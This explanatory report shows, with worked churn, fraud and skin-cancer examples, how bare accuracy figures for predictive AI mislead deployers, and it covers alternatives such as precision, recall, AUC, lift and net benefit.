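# How vague accuracy claims mislead businesses that use predictive AI

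## What an accuracy figure measures

Predictive AI is software that uses records of past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one, such as whether a customer will cancel, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or how many coats a shop will sell next week. The provider is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own decisions. A company that builds a system for its own use is both. Providers often describe how good a system is with a single percentage, as in "95% accurate". This report calls that percentage a headline accuracy figure when it is given without the test conditions needed to interpret it. Even when the figure is true, the deployer may be unable to tell from it whether the system will improve any decision.

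### From past records to a percentage

Suppose a subscription business wants to predict which subscribers will leave. Its records describe each past subscriber, including how long they had paid, how often they used the service and how often they complained, and show whether they later left. A learning program searches these records for combinations of the earlier facts that tended to go with leaving. It produces a model, a rule that takes the facts about a current subscriber and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Subscribers who resemble past leavers get higher scores.

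Before a score can lead to a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system's output triggers an action. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in the company's machine-learning course, illustrates this with a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both emails to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first, although the model and its scores are the same. The lesson also warns against treating 0.5 as the natural threshold, because it gives poor results if only one email in 10,000 is spam, or if losing a legitimate email does more harm than seeing a junk one.

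Some providers, such as Amazon's cloud business, AWS, give the customer a score and let the customer choose the cut-off. So a provider may have measured its advertised accuracy figure at a cut-off that the customer never uses.

The percentage comes from a test on records that developers kept back, because a model can do well on the records it learned from by memorising their quirks. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, describes the basic procedure, known as the holdout method, in which developers train the model on one part of the data, have it predict the outcomes in the other part (the test set), and count the wrong predictions. An accuracy figure therefore describes how the model did on particular past cases whose outcomes the developers already knew. It is a reliable guide to next quarter's customers only to the extent that they resemble those cases.

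### Model A

In this invented example, a company has 100,000 subscribers, and 5,000 of them leave in a quarter. The base rate, the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurs, is 5%. At the start of the quarter, the company runs Model A on all its subscribers, and at the chosen threshold the model flags 6,000 of them as likely to leave. By the end of the quarter, 2,500 of the flagged subscribers have left, along with 2,500 whom the model did not flag.

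| | Left | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,500 (true positives) | 3,500 (false positives) | 6,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,500 (false negatives) | 91,500 (true negatives) | 94,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Practitioners call this two-by-two table a confusion matrix. "Positive" only means that the predicted outcome is present, however unwelcome it may be. Four standard measures come straight out of the table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by:

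- Accuracy is the share of all cases predicted correctly: (2,500 + 91,500) / 100,000 = 94.0%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real: 2,500 / 6,000 = 41.7%.
- Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the model flagged: 2,500 / 5,000 = 50%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that the model correctly left alone: 91,500 / 95,000 = 96.3%.

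(The model makes 6,000 errors and also flags 6,000 customers. These are different groups of people. The totals match only because the model catches exactly as many leavers as it misses.)

All four numbers describe the same model in the same quarter. Precision and recall matter most to the manager of the team that phones flagged customers. They show that more than half of the calls go to people who were not going to leave, and that half of the people who do leave never get a call. The manager can't work out either fact from "94% accurate". Of the 94,000 correct predictions behind that figure, 91,500 were for customers who stayed and whom nobody had planned to phone. Google advises using accuracy only alongside other measures, and avoiding it where one outcome is much rarer than the other.

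### Forecasts of quantities

Model A's predictions are either right or wrong, but a forecast of how many coats a shop will sell is almost never exactly right, so there is no natural "percent correct" to report. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's risk framework, has a general definition of accuracy that fits such forecasts. It takes the definition from an international standard, which describes accuracy as the closeness of estimates to the true values. Technical work usually reports this closeness as a distance. The medical review *Predict, diagnose, and treat chronic kidney disease with machine learning* (2023) found that studies predicting quantities mostly reported some form of average error size.

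Forecast errors can be converted into an accuracy percentage in more than one way, and the choice of method can affect the result more than the forecast does. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 100 coats a week for three weeks and sells 80, then 100, then 125. If "accurate" means within 10% of actual sales, only one week's forecast passes, so accuracy is 33%. If accuracy means 100% minus the average percentage error, the errors are 25%, 0% and 20% of actual sales, which average 15%, so accuracy is 85%. Both calculations are correct. A deployer who hears only "85%" can't tell which one the provider used.

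### Other measures that go by the name

Even for yes/no predictions, people use the word "accuracy" for other measures. The most common is probably AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. AUC is a respectable measure, and in the kidney-disease review it tied with accuracy as the one researchers used most. But it describes how well a model ranks cases without applying a threshold, so it does not give the share of decisions that will be right.

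In a 2019 Scientific American opinion piece, *The Media's Coverage of AI is Bogus*, the data scientist Eric Siegel discusses Stanford researchers' announcement that a model could distinguish gay from straight men in photographs with 91% accuracy. The 91% was an AUC, which means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model picked out the gay man 91% of the time. Outside a laboratory, users of such a system would not encounter men in pairs like that. The researchers estimated that about 7% of men are gay, and Siegel points out that if the model were set to find two thirds of them, more than half of the men it picked out would be straight.

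Siegel also describes a variant in which researchers report the accuracy they would get if half the cases were positive. For Model A, this is the average of recall and specificity, or 73.2%. That is lower than the true accuracy of 94.0%, so a provider would gain nothing by reporting it for this model. Siegel's charge that the practice overstates performance is fair if the reader takes the number as the chance that a flag is correct, because only 41.7% of Model A's flags are correct. How common these substitutions are in business is less clear. Predictive Analytics World republished the piece in 2024 with a note that the problem was still holding up companies' machine-learning projects, but Siegel founded the conference series of that name, so this is not independent confirmation.

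Sometimes the wording of a claim leaves unclear which measure it reports. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app with a claimed "99.8% accuracy" in detecting melanoma. The news headline it cites describes this as accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which sounds more like the share of people cleared by the app who are in fact free of cancer. That is a fifth way to divide up the table. For Model A, it would be 91,500 of the 94,000 unflagged customers, or 97.3%. This looks better than the model's 94.0% accuracy, but the model still misses half of the customers who leave.

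Accuracy has an even broader meaning in European law. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". In its *Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission tells the bodies drafting the technical standards to read this as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The Commission warns them not to confuse this with "statistical accuracy", the share of correct predictions, which it treats as one of several possible metrics. A provider's lawyer and data scientist can therefore both call Model A accurate and mean different things.

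### What a bare "94% accurate" leaves out

Even if the deployer has established that the 94% is the share of correct predictions, it still lacks most of the information it needs. NIST holds that accuracy measurements should always come with clearly defined, realistic test sets and details of the test method. In *When Predictive AI Fails in the Wild*, written for lawyers who handle disputes over disappointing systems, the statistician James Scott (2025) observes that a phrase like "accurate recommendations" may specify no target, metric, population or acceptable error rate. For Model A, the deployer would have to ask the provider about the following.

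- Which outcome the model predicts. Scott's example is a clothing retailer's size-recommendation tool. Its developers might have trained it to predict the size a customer buys, or the size a customer keeps, or the chance of a return, and a tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. "Leaving" is just as slippery. It might mean cancelling, failing to renew, or going quiet for two months while still paying.

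- Over what period. Five percent of subscribers leave in a quarter. If they keep leaving at that pace, about 1.7% leave in a month and about 18.5% in a year. Predicting each of these is a different task with a different base rate, and 94% would be a poor result on the first and a very good one on the last.

- On whose cases. The test set might hold this company's subscribers, another client's, or a public dataset from years ago. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates two things that one accuracy figure can stand for: performance on the exact items in the test, and performance across the wider population of similar items. NIST had tests of language models in mind, but the distinction carries over. A deployer cares about the wider population, and needs its own customers to belong to it.

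- With how many test cases. The uncertainty in an accuracy figure shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If the provider tested Model A on all 100,000 subscribers, chance alone would move the 94.0% by only about 0.15 points either way. With 200 test cases the plausible range runs from roughly 91% to 97%. The position for recall is much worse, because 200 subscribers would include only about ten leavers. Finding five of the ten gives a recall of 50%, but the true value could easily be 20% or 80%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to document how they estimated this uncertainty. The usual method in machine learning, called bootstrapping, is to draw many alternative test sets from the same data and see how far the figure moves.

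- At what threshold. Every number in the list of four measures above belongs to the cut-off at which Model A flags 6,000 people. Lower the cut-off until the model flags everyone, and recall rises to 100% while accuracy falls to 5%. A provider can also tune the threshold to make one chosen measure look as good as possible, and Google notes that users very often do tune it this way. That is reasonable if the chosen measure is the one the deployer cares about.

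- Against what baseline. A baseline is the simple rule that a model must beat to be worth having, such as "next month's sales will equal last month's". For subscribers the obvious one is "nobody leaves". It needs no data and no software, it never identifies a single departing customer, and in this company it is right about 95,000 people out of 100,000. That makes it 95.0% accurate, one point better than Model A.

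## Rare outcomes and inflated accuracy

The "nobody leaves" baseline is one percentage point more accurate than Model A, but no retention manager would choose it because it gives the team nobody to call. Data scientists call this the accuracy paradox. The baseline makes 5,000 errors, one for each customer who leaves. Model A avoids 2,500 of those errors by correctly flagging customers who leave, but adds 3,500 by flagging customers who stay. It therefore makes 1,000 more errors than the baseline, which lowers its accuracy by one percentage point across 100,000 customers.

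A model is more accurate than predicting that nobody will leave only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, so its precision must be above 50%. Many useful models have lower precision. If a phone call is cheap and a lost customer is expensive, it may be worth calling everyone on a list where 42% are customers who would actually leave.

In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Siemens researchers Pfab and Rothering (2025) report the paradox in factory data. Inspection machines photograph soldered circuit boards and flag suspected defects, but most of the flags are false alarms that staff have to check by hand. The researchers trained five models to filter out the false alarms. Only about 1% of the cases in their data were real defects, so a dummy model that labels every case a false alarm scored 99.2% accuracy. Only one trained model beat it, at 99.3%.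 The other four scored between 96.4% and 98.7%.

### Why the common outcome dominates

Accuracy is a weighted average of two of the measures from Model A's table:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × specificity

For Model A this gives 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.963 = 0.025 + 0.915 = 0.94. Customers who stay contribute 91.5 of the 94 points. With nothing else changed, Model A's accuracy would be 96.5% if it found every leaver and 91.5% if it found none. The company bought the model to find leavers, yet its success at that task can change accuracy by only five points. At a base rate of 1%, the range is one point. In extreme cases, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, accuracy can approach 100% when a model puts every case in the majority class.

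### Working out precision from the base rate

The base rate also decides how many of a model's flags are correct:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

The top line counts the correct flags and the bottom line counts all flags. Suppose Model B, also invented, has 90% recall and 90% specificity. For every 1,000 cases:

| Base rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Model B's accuracy | Accuracy of "nobody" |
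|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 90% | 95% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 90% | 99% |

Model B is the same in every row, and its accuracy stays the same because its recall and specificity happen to be equal. But if a team relied on the first row and expected nine in ten flags to be correct, only one in twelve would be correct under the conditions of the last row.

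This is how a balanced test set, in which developers arrange for half the cases to be positive, makes a product look better than it will be in use. The provider can truthfully report 90% accuracy and 90% precision, but a deployer with a 5% base rate will get the results in the second row. Developers often have a decent reason to balance a test set or enrich it with positive cases, because when leavers are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to measure recall with any confidence. Enrichment doesn't distort recall or specificity, since each is a share within one group. The provider misleads deployers when it reports accuracy or precision from the enriched set as if those figures would carry over. A deployer who knows the recall and specificity can put its own base rate into the formula to estimate precision realistically, provided its customers behave like the ones in the test.

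Siegel cites *The Bestseller Code*, which claimed that an algorithm could tell with 80% accuracy whether a manuscript would reach the New York Times list. Half the books in the test set were bestsellers, compared with about one in 200 in the wider collection studied. Siegel puts the chance that a flagged manuscript becomes a bestseller at under 2%. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a precision of 1.97% if recall and specificity are both 80% and the base rate is 0.5%.

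### AUC and the "accuracy fallacy"

AUC always compares one real case with one non-case, so it is a balanced test. To calculate it, developers lower the threshold from the top of the score range to the bottom, recording the recall and the false positive rate (the share of non-cases flagged) at each step. They plot these two rates against each other to get the ROC curve, and AUC is the area under it. Each rate is a share of a single group, so if the company signed up another million loyal subscribers with the same spread of scores, the AUC would stay the same, but the number of false alarms at any given threshold would rise roughly elevenfold.

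For this reason, a model with a high AUC can still produce a poor list of flagged cases. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating medical-image analysis, gives an example with a rare positive class in which the AUC is 0.95 but average precision, which summarises the share of flags that are correct across all thresholds, is only 0.32. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) notes that when imbalance is severe, even a false positive rate of 10% may be too high in practice. Model B has that rate in its last row, where it produces eleven false alarms for every real case.

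Siegel calls reporting AUC as accuracy the "accuracy fallacy". His best-known case is the Stanford study of sexual orientation, and the press coverage shows how the misreading spreads. MIT Technology Review's *Facial recognition is getting incredibly powerful and ever more controversial* said that the software could distinguish gay from heterosexual men "in 81 percent of cases from just a single photo", without mentioning that the figure comes from comparing pairs of men. Siegel's list also includes IBM's claim that it could predict with 95% accuracy which employees would quit, though he does not show the calculation behind that entry.

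Siegel uses the same name for accuracy measured on balanced test sets. One of his examples is a report in The Register that machine learning could predict the onset of psychosis with 90% accuracy from a patient's conversations. He objects that this is the accuracy you would get if half of all patients developed psychosis, and that the figure is based on ten people.

In *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density*, Rezaii, Walker and Wolff (2019) analysed interviews with 40 people who showed early warning signs of psychosis, and followed them for two years or until psychosis began. They trained a model on 30 people, seven of whom developed psychosis, and tested it on the other ten, five of whom did. The model's 90% accuracy on the test means it classified nine of those ten people correctly. With so few people, chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 60%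 to 98% for its true accuracy.

The 90% accuracy reflects one error in a test group of ten people, five of whom became ill. The model either missed one of those five or raised one false alarm, and the difference greatly affects how reliable its flags are. At a base rate of 23%, as in the training group, the test result implies that every flag is correct if the error was a miss, but only about 60% are if it was a false alarm. The paper's summary gives the 90% but omits the size and make-up of the test group, so Siegel's complaint about the headline figure is fair. His suggestion that the researchers buried the details is too harsh, because the five-and-five split appears near the start of the results. An earlier version of their model, which used only one of the two speech markers, also shows the accuracy paradox. It scored 86.7% on the training group, where predicting that nobody would become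 ill would score 76.7%, but it found only three of the seven people who did.

### A skin-cancer app at 99.8%

DERM, the skin-cancer app that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss, is made by the British company Skin Analytics. It assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions that doctors have referred as possible cancers. Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* claims a "99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer". If this meant ordinary accuracy, the figure would mean little, because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, a system that always output "no melanoma" could score about as high in the general population.

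The company's wording suggests that the 99.8% is instead the share of cleared cases that are free of cancer, which medical researchers call negative predictive value. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports negative predictive values of 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers. The poster concerns a device of the same regulatory class, and two members of the team also worked on an earlier study of DERM. The 99.8% is therefore very probably a negative predictive value too.

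*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) followed DERM in two English hospital trusts in 2021 and 2022. The research team included Skin Analytics staff. In Birmingham, the first version of DERM assessed 4,635 lesions, of which 140 were melanomas, a base rate of 3%.

| | Melanoma | Not melanoma | Total |
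|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled melanoma | 133 | 1,852 | 1,985 |
| Not labelled melanoma | 7 | 2,643 | 2,650 |

Of the 2,650 "no melanoma" labels, 2,643 were correct, which is a negative predictive value of 99.7%. Only 6.7% of the melanoma labels were correct, and overall accuracy was 60%. Labeling everyone as free of melanoma would have been 97% accurate. The second version was 81% accurate, still well below that baseline.

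None of this makes DERM a bad product. The hospitals wanted to find lesions that could safely leave the urgent queue, and for that job a missed melanoma matters far more than a false alarm. Among lesions that DERM did not label melanoma, the risk of melanoma was about a quarter of one percent, down from 3%. Buyers need this comparison because even a useless test can have a high negative predictive value when the disease is rare. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, which the UK health department commissioned, reports that 6% of urgent skin-cancer referrals in England prove to be cancer. If a tool cleared those patients by tossing a coin, about 94% of the people it cleared would not have cancer. The achievement is therefore the improvement from 94% to 99.8%, which looks much larger when the 99.8% is reported alone.

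Negative predictive value also falls as the disease becomes more common. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) compared DERM's output with laboratory results for 353 biopsied lesions. Recall was 95.3%, close to the Birmingham figures, but negative predictive value was 85%. The paper's figures imply that roughly 42% of these lesions were cancers, and DERM correctly cleared only 21% of the benign ones. Doctors had already judged these lesions worrying enough to biopsy, so negative predictive value should be much higher for patients in the ordinary queue.

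Later retellings have added to the confusion. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* says DERM rules out melanoma "with 99.96% accuracy". BBC News' *AI used for skin cancer checks at London hospital* gives the hospital's figure as 99% accuracy "in diagnosing benign cases". That sounds like specificity, the share of benign lesions correctly identified as benign. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, DERM's specificity ranged from 41% to 73%, depending on the version and the hospital.

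### What to use instead

Most specialists agree that plain accuracy is the wrong measure for rare outcomes, but they disagree about the replacement. The invented models show why. Here they are at the subscription company's 5% base rate:

| | "Nobody leaves" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers flagged | 0 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| Leavers found | 0 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
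| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 73.2% | 90.0% |
| F1 | 0% | 45.5% | 47.4% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, ranks the three in the reverse order from accuracy. It gives the do-nothing rule only 50%, and a model's score is the same on a balanced test set as on a realistic one. But it doesn't measure precision, so Model B scores 90% even at a 1% base rate, where eleven of every twelve of its flags are false.

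F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low. It ignores the customers who were correctly left alone, so a large majority of them can't inflate it. But it gives precision and recall equal weight whatever they are worth to the business, and it can hide large differences between models. Models A and B have nearly the same F1, although Model B finds 2,000 more leavers and needs 8,000 more phone calls. Developers can adjust the formula to give more weight to recall or precision, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the effect of the adjustment is non-linear, which makes it hard to choose a setting that matches a given priority.

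In the circuit-board study, these measures ranked two models in opposite order on real data. Pfab and Rothering reported F1 and the Youden score, which is balanced accuracy on a different scale, taken at the most favourable threshold. A "balanced" random forest, a method that corrects for rare outcomes during training, scored 0.30 on F1, against 0.47 for a nearest-neighbour model. The random forest had the higher Youden score, 0.92 against 0.88.

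They then set a target, as a factory might, of cutting manual checks by at least 40% while letting through no more than 1% of real defects. When they retrained the models for this target and fixed the thresholds in advance, XGBoost, which had scored best on every standard measure, missed it on average. An ordinary random forest met it, as did the balanced random forest, which had the lowest accuracy and F1 of all the methods they had trained. Results varied widely across the ten runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but the finding that standard measures did not identify the models that met the target is more solid.

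Some researchers prefer to summarise performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on one threshold. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. A random ranking has an area about equal to the base rate, so a score of 0.32 on a 1% outcome is far above chance. Many researchers treat this measure as the proper substitute for AUC when outcomes are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on fraud-like problems, still gives that reason for using it, as do Pfab and Rothering.

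McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the rule is wrong. AUC is one minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each leaver's score in turn. The precision-recall area is calculated the same way, except that each rate is first divided by the share of all customers flagged at that threshold and multiplied by one minus the base rate. At Model A's threshold, for instance, one minus the adjusted rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.0368 / 0.06, or 41.7%, which is the model's precision. Near the top of the ranking, the model has flagged few customers, so the divisor is small and each false alarm counts heavily.

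Swapping two neighbouring customers who are in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more if they are near the top. The choice between the measures should therefore depend on which part of the ranking matters to the user, not only on how rare the outcome is. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC where missed cases are expensive or where nobody yet knows how the model will be used, and the precision-recall area where false alarms are expensive and users will look only at the top of the list.

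They also found that the precision-recall area tends to reward improvements in whichever subgroup has the higher base rate. In a simulation with groups at 5% and 1%, choosing models by this area improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the test it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and clearer where they differed more. If a company's monthly subscribers cancel more often than its annual ones, choosing models this way could improve the ranking of monthly subscribers without improving the ranking of annual ones.

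McDermott and colleagues searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated this popular rule. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 of the others cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Their argument is strong for choosing the better of two models. They set aside the complaint that AUC looks misleadingly high, reasoning that the height of a score doesn't matter when you are only comparing models. But a buyer who sees one number in a brochure is not comparing models, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.32 in *Metrics reloaded* matters a lot to that buyer. They accept that AUC may be a limited way to communicate performance, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

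*Resolving power* (2023) warns that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when samples are small and outcomes are rare, which is when people recommend it. According to the benchmark of preprocessing methods, the area under the curve changes if the test set's imbalance differs from the real one, and the order of the models may change too. The area also depends on how it is calculated. In the circuit-board study, the dummy scored 0.504 even though it can't rank anything and a random ranking would score about 0.008. The likely cause is a straight line drawn between the two ends of its curve, at precisions of 1 and 0.008, which average 0.504.

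Marketing teams often use lift instead. Lift in the top decile is the precision among the highest-scored tenth of customers divided by the base rate. If 3,000 of the 10,000 highest-scored subscribers leave and the base rate is 5%, precision is 30% and lift is 6, so the list contains six times as many leavers as a random list of the same size. This measure suits a team that can phone only about a tenth of its customers. Lift is hard to compare between companies because its maximum depends on the base rate. The highest possible top-decile lift is 10 at a company where 5% of customers leave and 5 at one where 20% leave, so a lift of 4 is mediocre at the first and close to the maximum at the second.

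The best metric depends on the decision. For a retention team that can make 6,000 calls, precision and recall at 6,000 flags, measured at the company's own base rate, are probably the most useful. AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve are more useful earlier, when developers are choosing between candidate models.

### When plain accuracy is enough

Accuracy is a good measure when the outcomes are about equally common in real use and the two kinds of error do similar damage. For example, a helpdesk might sort messages into billing and technical queues, with half belonging in each. A misrouted message wastes a few minutes in either queue, and a rule that sent everything to billing would be right only half the time. If the test messages resemble the real ones, a manager who hears that the system is "94% accurate" knows nearly everything worth knowing about its performance.

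Accuracy can be the right measure even when the outcome is rare. If the two errors cost the same, the best rule is the one that makes the fewest errors, whatever the base rate, and "nobody leaves" is a better rule than Model A. At the subscription company, equal costs would mean that a wasted phone call costs as much as a lost customer.

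## Mistakes that cost different amounts

Accuracy falls by the same amount whether a customer leaves unnoticed or gets an offer they didn't need. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, an older paper on comparing models when costs are uncertain, points out that these mistakes rarely cost the same. How much this matters depends on the sums involved, so the subscription company needs to know what each mistake costs.

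Suppose the company sends every flagged customer a retention offer that costs $10, whether or not the customer was about to go. Of the customers who would otherwise have left, 30% accept and stay, and each customer kept is worth $200. An offer to a would-be leaver then brings in 0.3 × $200 = $60 on average, or $50 after the cost of the offer. An offer to somebody who would have stayed anyway loses $10. Missing a leaver therefore costs the company five times as much as wasting an offer. (Real customers differ in how they respond to offers, which complicates these sums.)

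Now another provider offers the company Model C, which is more cautious. It flags only 1,500 customers, of whom 1,000 leave.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Customers flagged | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Leavers found | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Leavers missed | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Wasted offers | 3,500 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| Value of customers kept | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of offers | $60,000 | $15,000 |
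| Profit | $90,000 | $45,000 |

Model C is more accurate than both Model A and the prediction that nobody leaves, but it earns half as much as Model A. It saves $30,000 by avoiding 3,000 wasted offers and loses $75,000 by missing another 1,500 leavers. Its accuracy is higher because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, and Model C makes 1,500 fewer errors in total.

### The break-even probability

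An offer is worth sending if its expected return covers its cost. For a customer who has probability p of leaving, that means:

p × 0.3 × $200 > $10, so p > 10 / 60 = 1/6

The company should make an offer to anyone whose chance of leaving is above about 16.7%, which is 10 / (10 + 50). In general, the break-even probability is the loss from acting on a false alarm, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from acting on a real case.

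The break-even probability for accuracy is always one half, because flagging a customer raises expected accuracy only if the customer is more likely to leave than to stay. Flagging a customer whose probability of leaving is between 1/6 and 1/2 therefore raises expected profit but lowers expected accuracy. If Model A's list includes everyone on Model C's list, 1,500 of the 4,500 extra customers are leavers, or one in three. Sending offers to all 4,500 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points and earns another $45,000.

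One threshold may not suit every customer. With the same offer cost and acceptance rate, the break-even probability is 1/12 for a subscriber worth $400 and 1/3 for one worth $100. *FraudFox* (2026), a paper on online fraud, applies the same reasoning to individual orders. It compares the expected profit from letting an order through with the expected profit from investigating it, using the order's price, the profit margin, the cost of an investigator's time and the cost of annoying an honest customer. It can therefore be more profitable to investigate one order and let another through, even if both have the same fraud score.

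### Net benefit

Net benefit puts these unequal costs into a single score. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by their relative cost, per case:

net benefit = TP / n − (t / (1 − t)) × FP / n

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of cases, and t is the break-even probability. At t = 1/6, the weight t / (1 − t) is 1/5, so five wasted offers cancel out the benefit of finding one leaver.

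- Model A: 0.025 − 0.035 / 5 = 0.018
- Model C: 0.010 − 0.005 / 5 = 0.009

The net benefits have the same two-to-one ratio as the profits because net benefit is the average profit per customer divided by the profit per true positive. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* explains that net benefit comes from an older formula by Peirce, which multiplies the true positives by the profit on each, subtracts the false positives multiplied by the loss on each, and divides by the number of cases. Multiplying net benefit by the $50 profit per true positive and the 100,000 customers gives the total profit, so 0.018 becomes $90,000 and 0.009 becomes $45,000.

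Doctors use the version with t because they can't easily put a price on a missed cancer, but they can often say how likely a disease would have to be before they treated it. A doctor who would treat at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Businesses usually know their costs better, so they can calculate t from them, as above.

Net benefit is always zero if the company does nothing. If the company sends everyone an offer, net benefit is 0.05 − 0.95 / 5 = −0.14, a loss of $700,000. A model is worth using only if it beats both alternatives. Net benefit is above zero exactly when precision is above t, a rule that *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses to explain results to clinicians. Here t is 16.7%, and Model A's precision of 41.7% is far above it, so its list makes money.

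Model B, from the previous section, does better still. It correctly flags 4,500 leavers and wastes 9,500 offers, for a net benefit of 0.026 and a profit of $130,000, although it is the least accurate of the three. At these prices, the models' ranking by accuracy is the exact reverse of their ranking by profit.

### When the costs are uncertain

The company may not know how much an offer will cost. In the next table, each model's list stays the same and only the cost of the offer changes.

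| Cost of an offer | Break-even probability | Offer to everyone | Model B | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 3.3% | $100,000 | $242,000 | $138,000 | $57,000 |
| $10 | 16.7% | −$700,000 | $130,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| $18 | 30% | −$1,500,000 | $18,000 | $42,000 | $33,000 |
| $30 | 50% | −$2,700,000 | −$150,000 | −$30,000 | $15,000 |

Model B is the best choice up to $15, Model A between $15 and $20, and Model C above $20. In the last row, where the two mistakes cost the same, the options rank in the same order by profit as by accuracy: Model C, doing nothing, Model A, Model B.

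A decision curve graphs this kind of comparison. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in medicine in 2006. The graph plots net benefit against the break-even probability for the model, for treating everyone and for treating no one. The analyst sets the model's threshold to the break-even probability at each point on the curve, so at 30% the model flags only customers with scores of 30% or more. This makes sense only if about 30% of customers with a score of 30% leave.

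Cost curves, which Drummond and Holte developed in computer science, show expected loss instead of benefit, so lower is better. A model with a fixed list of flags appears as a straight line. Model A's line is $150,000 plus $1,000 for every dollar an offer costs, and Model C's is $240,000 minus $3,500 for every dollar. The lines cross when an offer costs $20. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, a comment by one of the method's inventors, stresses that analysts can compare models this way without knowing the error costs or the base rate in advance.

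Millard, Sperrin and colleagues show in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) that decision curves are equivalent to one kind of cost curve, the Brier curve. At any single threshold the two always pick the same model, but they can disagree when somebody compares or averages results across thresholds, because they use different units. Net benefit is measured in true positives, and each is worth the same at every threshold. In the table, though, finding a leaver is worth $50 when an offer costs $10 and $30 when it costs $30. A Brier curve instead keeps the sum of the two error costs fixed, which suits this example because the sum is always $60 ($50 + $10, or $30 + $30). If the company were unsure about the $200 or the 30% instead of the cost of an offer, the sum would change and neither method's units would fit. Millard and colleagues conclude that both sets of assumptions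 hold only in quite specific circumstances, and recommend working out the costs for the case at hand.

### Averaging over the plausible range

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers mostly evaluate models for the wrong kind of decision. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among the papers with yes/no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, reported accuracy, as did 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC. Measures that judge the predicted probabilities, such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome), appeared in fewer than 15%.

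The team repeated the analysis with a larger model on the papers with yes/no classifiers, found the same pattern, and checked a handful by hand. The counts for accuracy and AUC are probably about right, but they show only which measures the papers reported, not which ones they relied on. They also cover research papers, not sales brochures.

Flores and colleagues sort evaluation measures by whether each case can be decided on its own or a quota limits the number of flags, and by whether the threshold is known when choosing the model. They say that most real decisions are independent ones with an uncertain threshold, and for these they recommend averaging a model's losses over the thresholds that might plausibly apply. Accuracy uses only one threshold, one half. AUC covers many, but weights them by the model's own scores, so how much each mistake counts depends in effect on the model being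 evaluated. Their claim about what most decisions are like is less secure than their counts. The larger language model labeled the decisions as overwhelmingly independent, but the researchers left this result out of their summary because the judgment required more complex reasoning.

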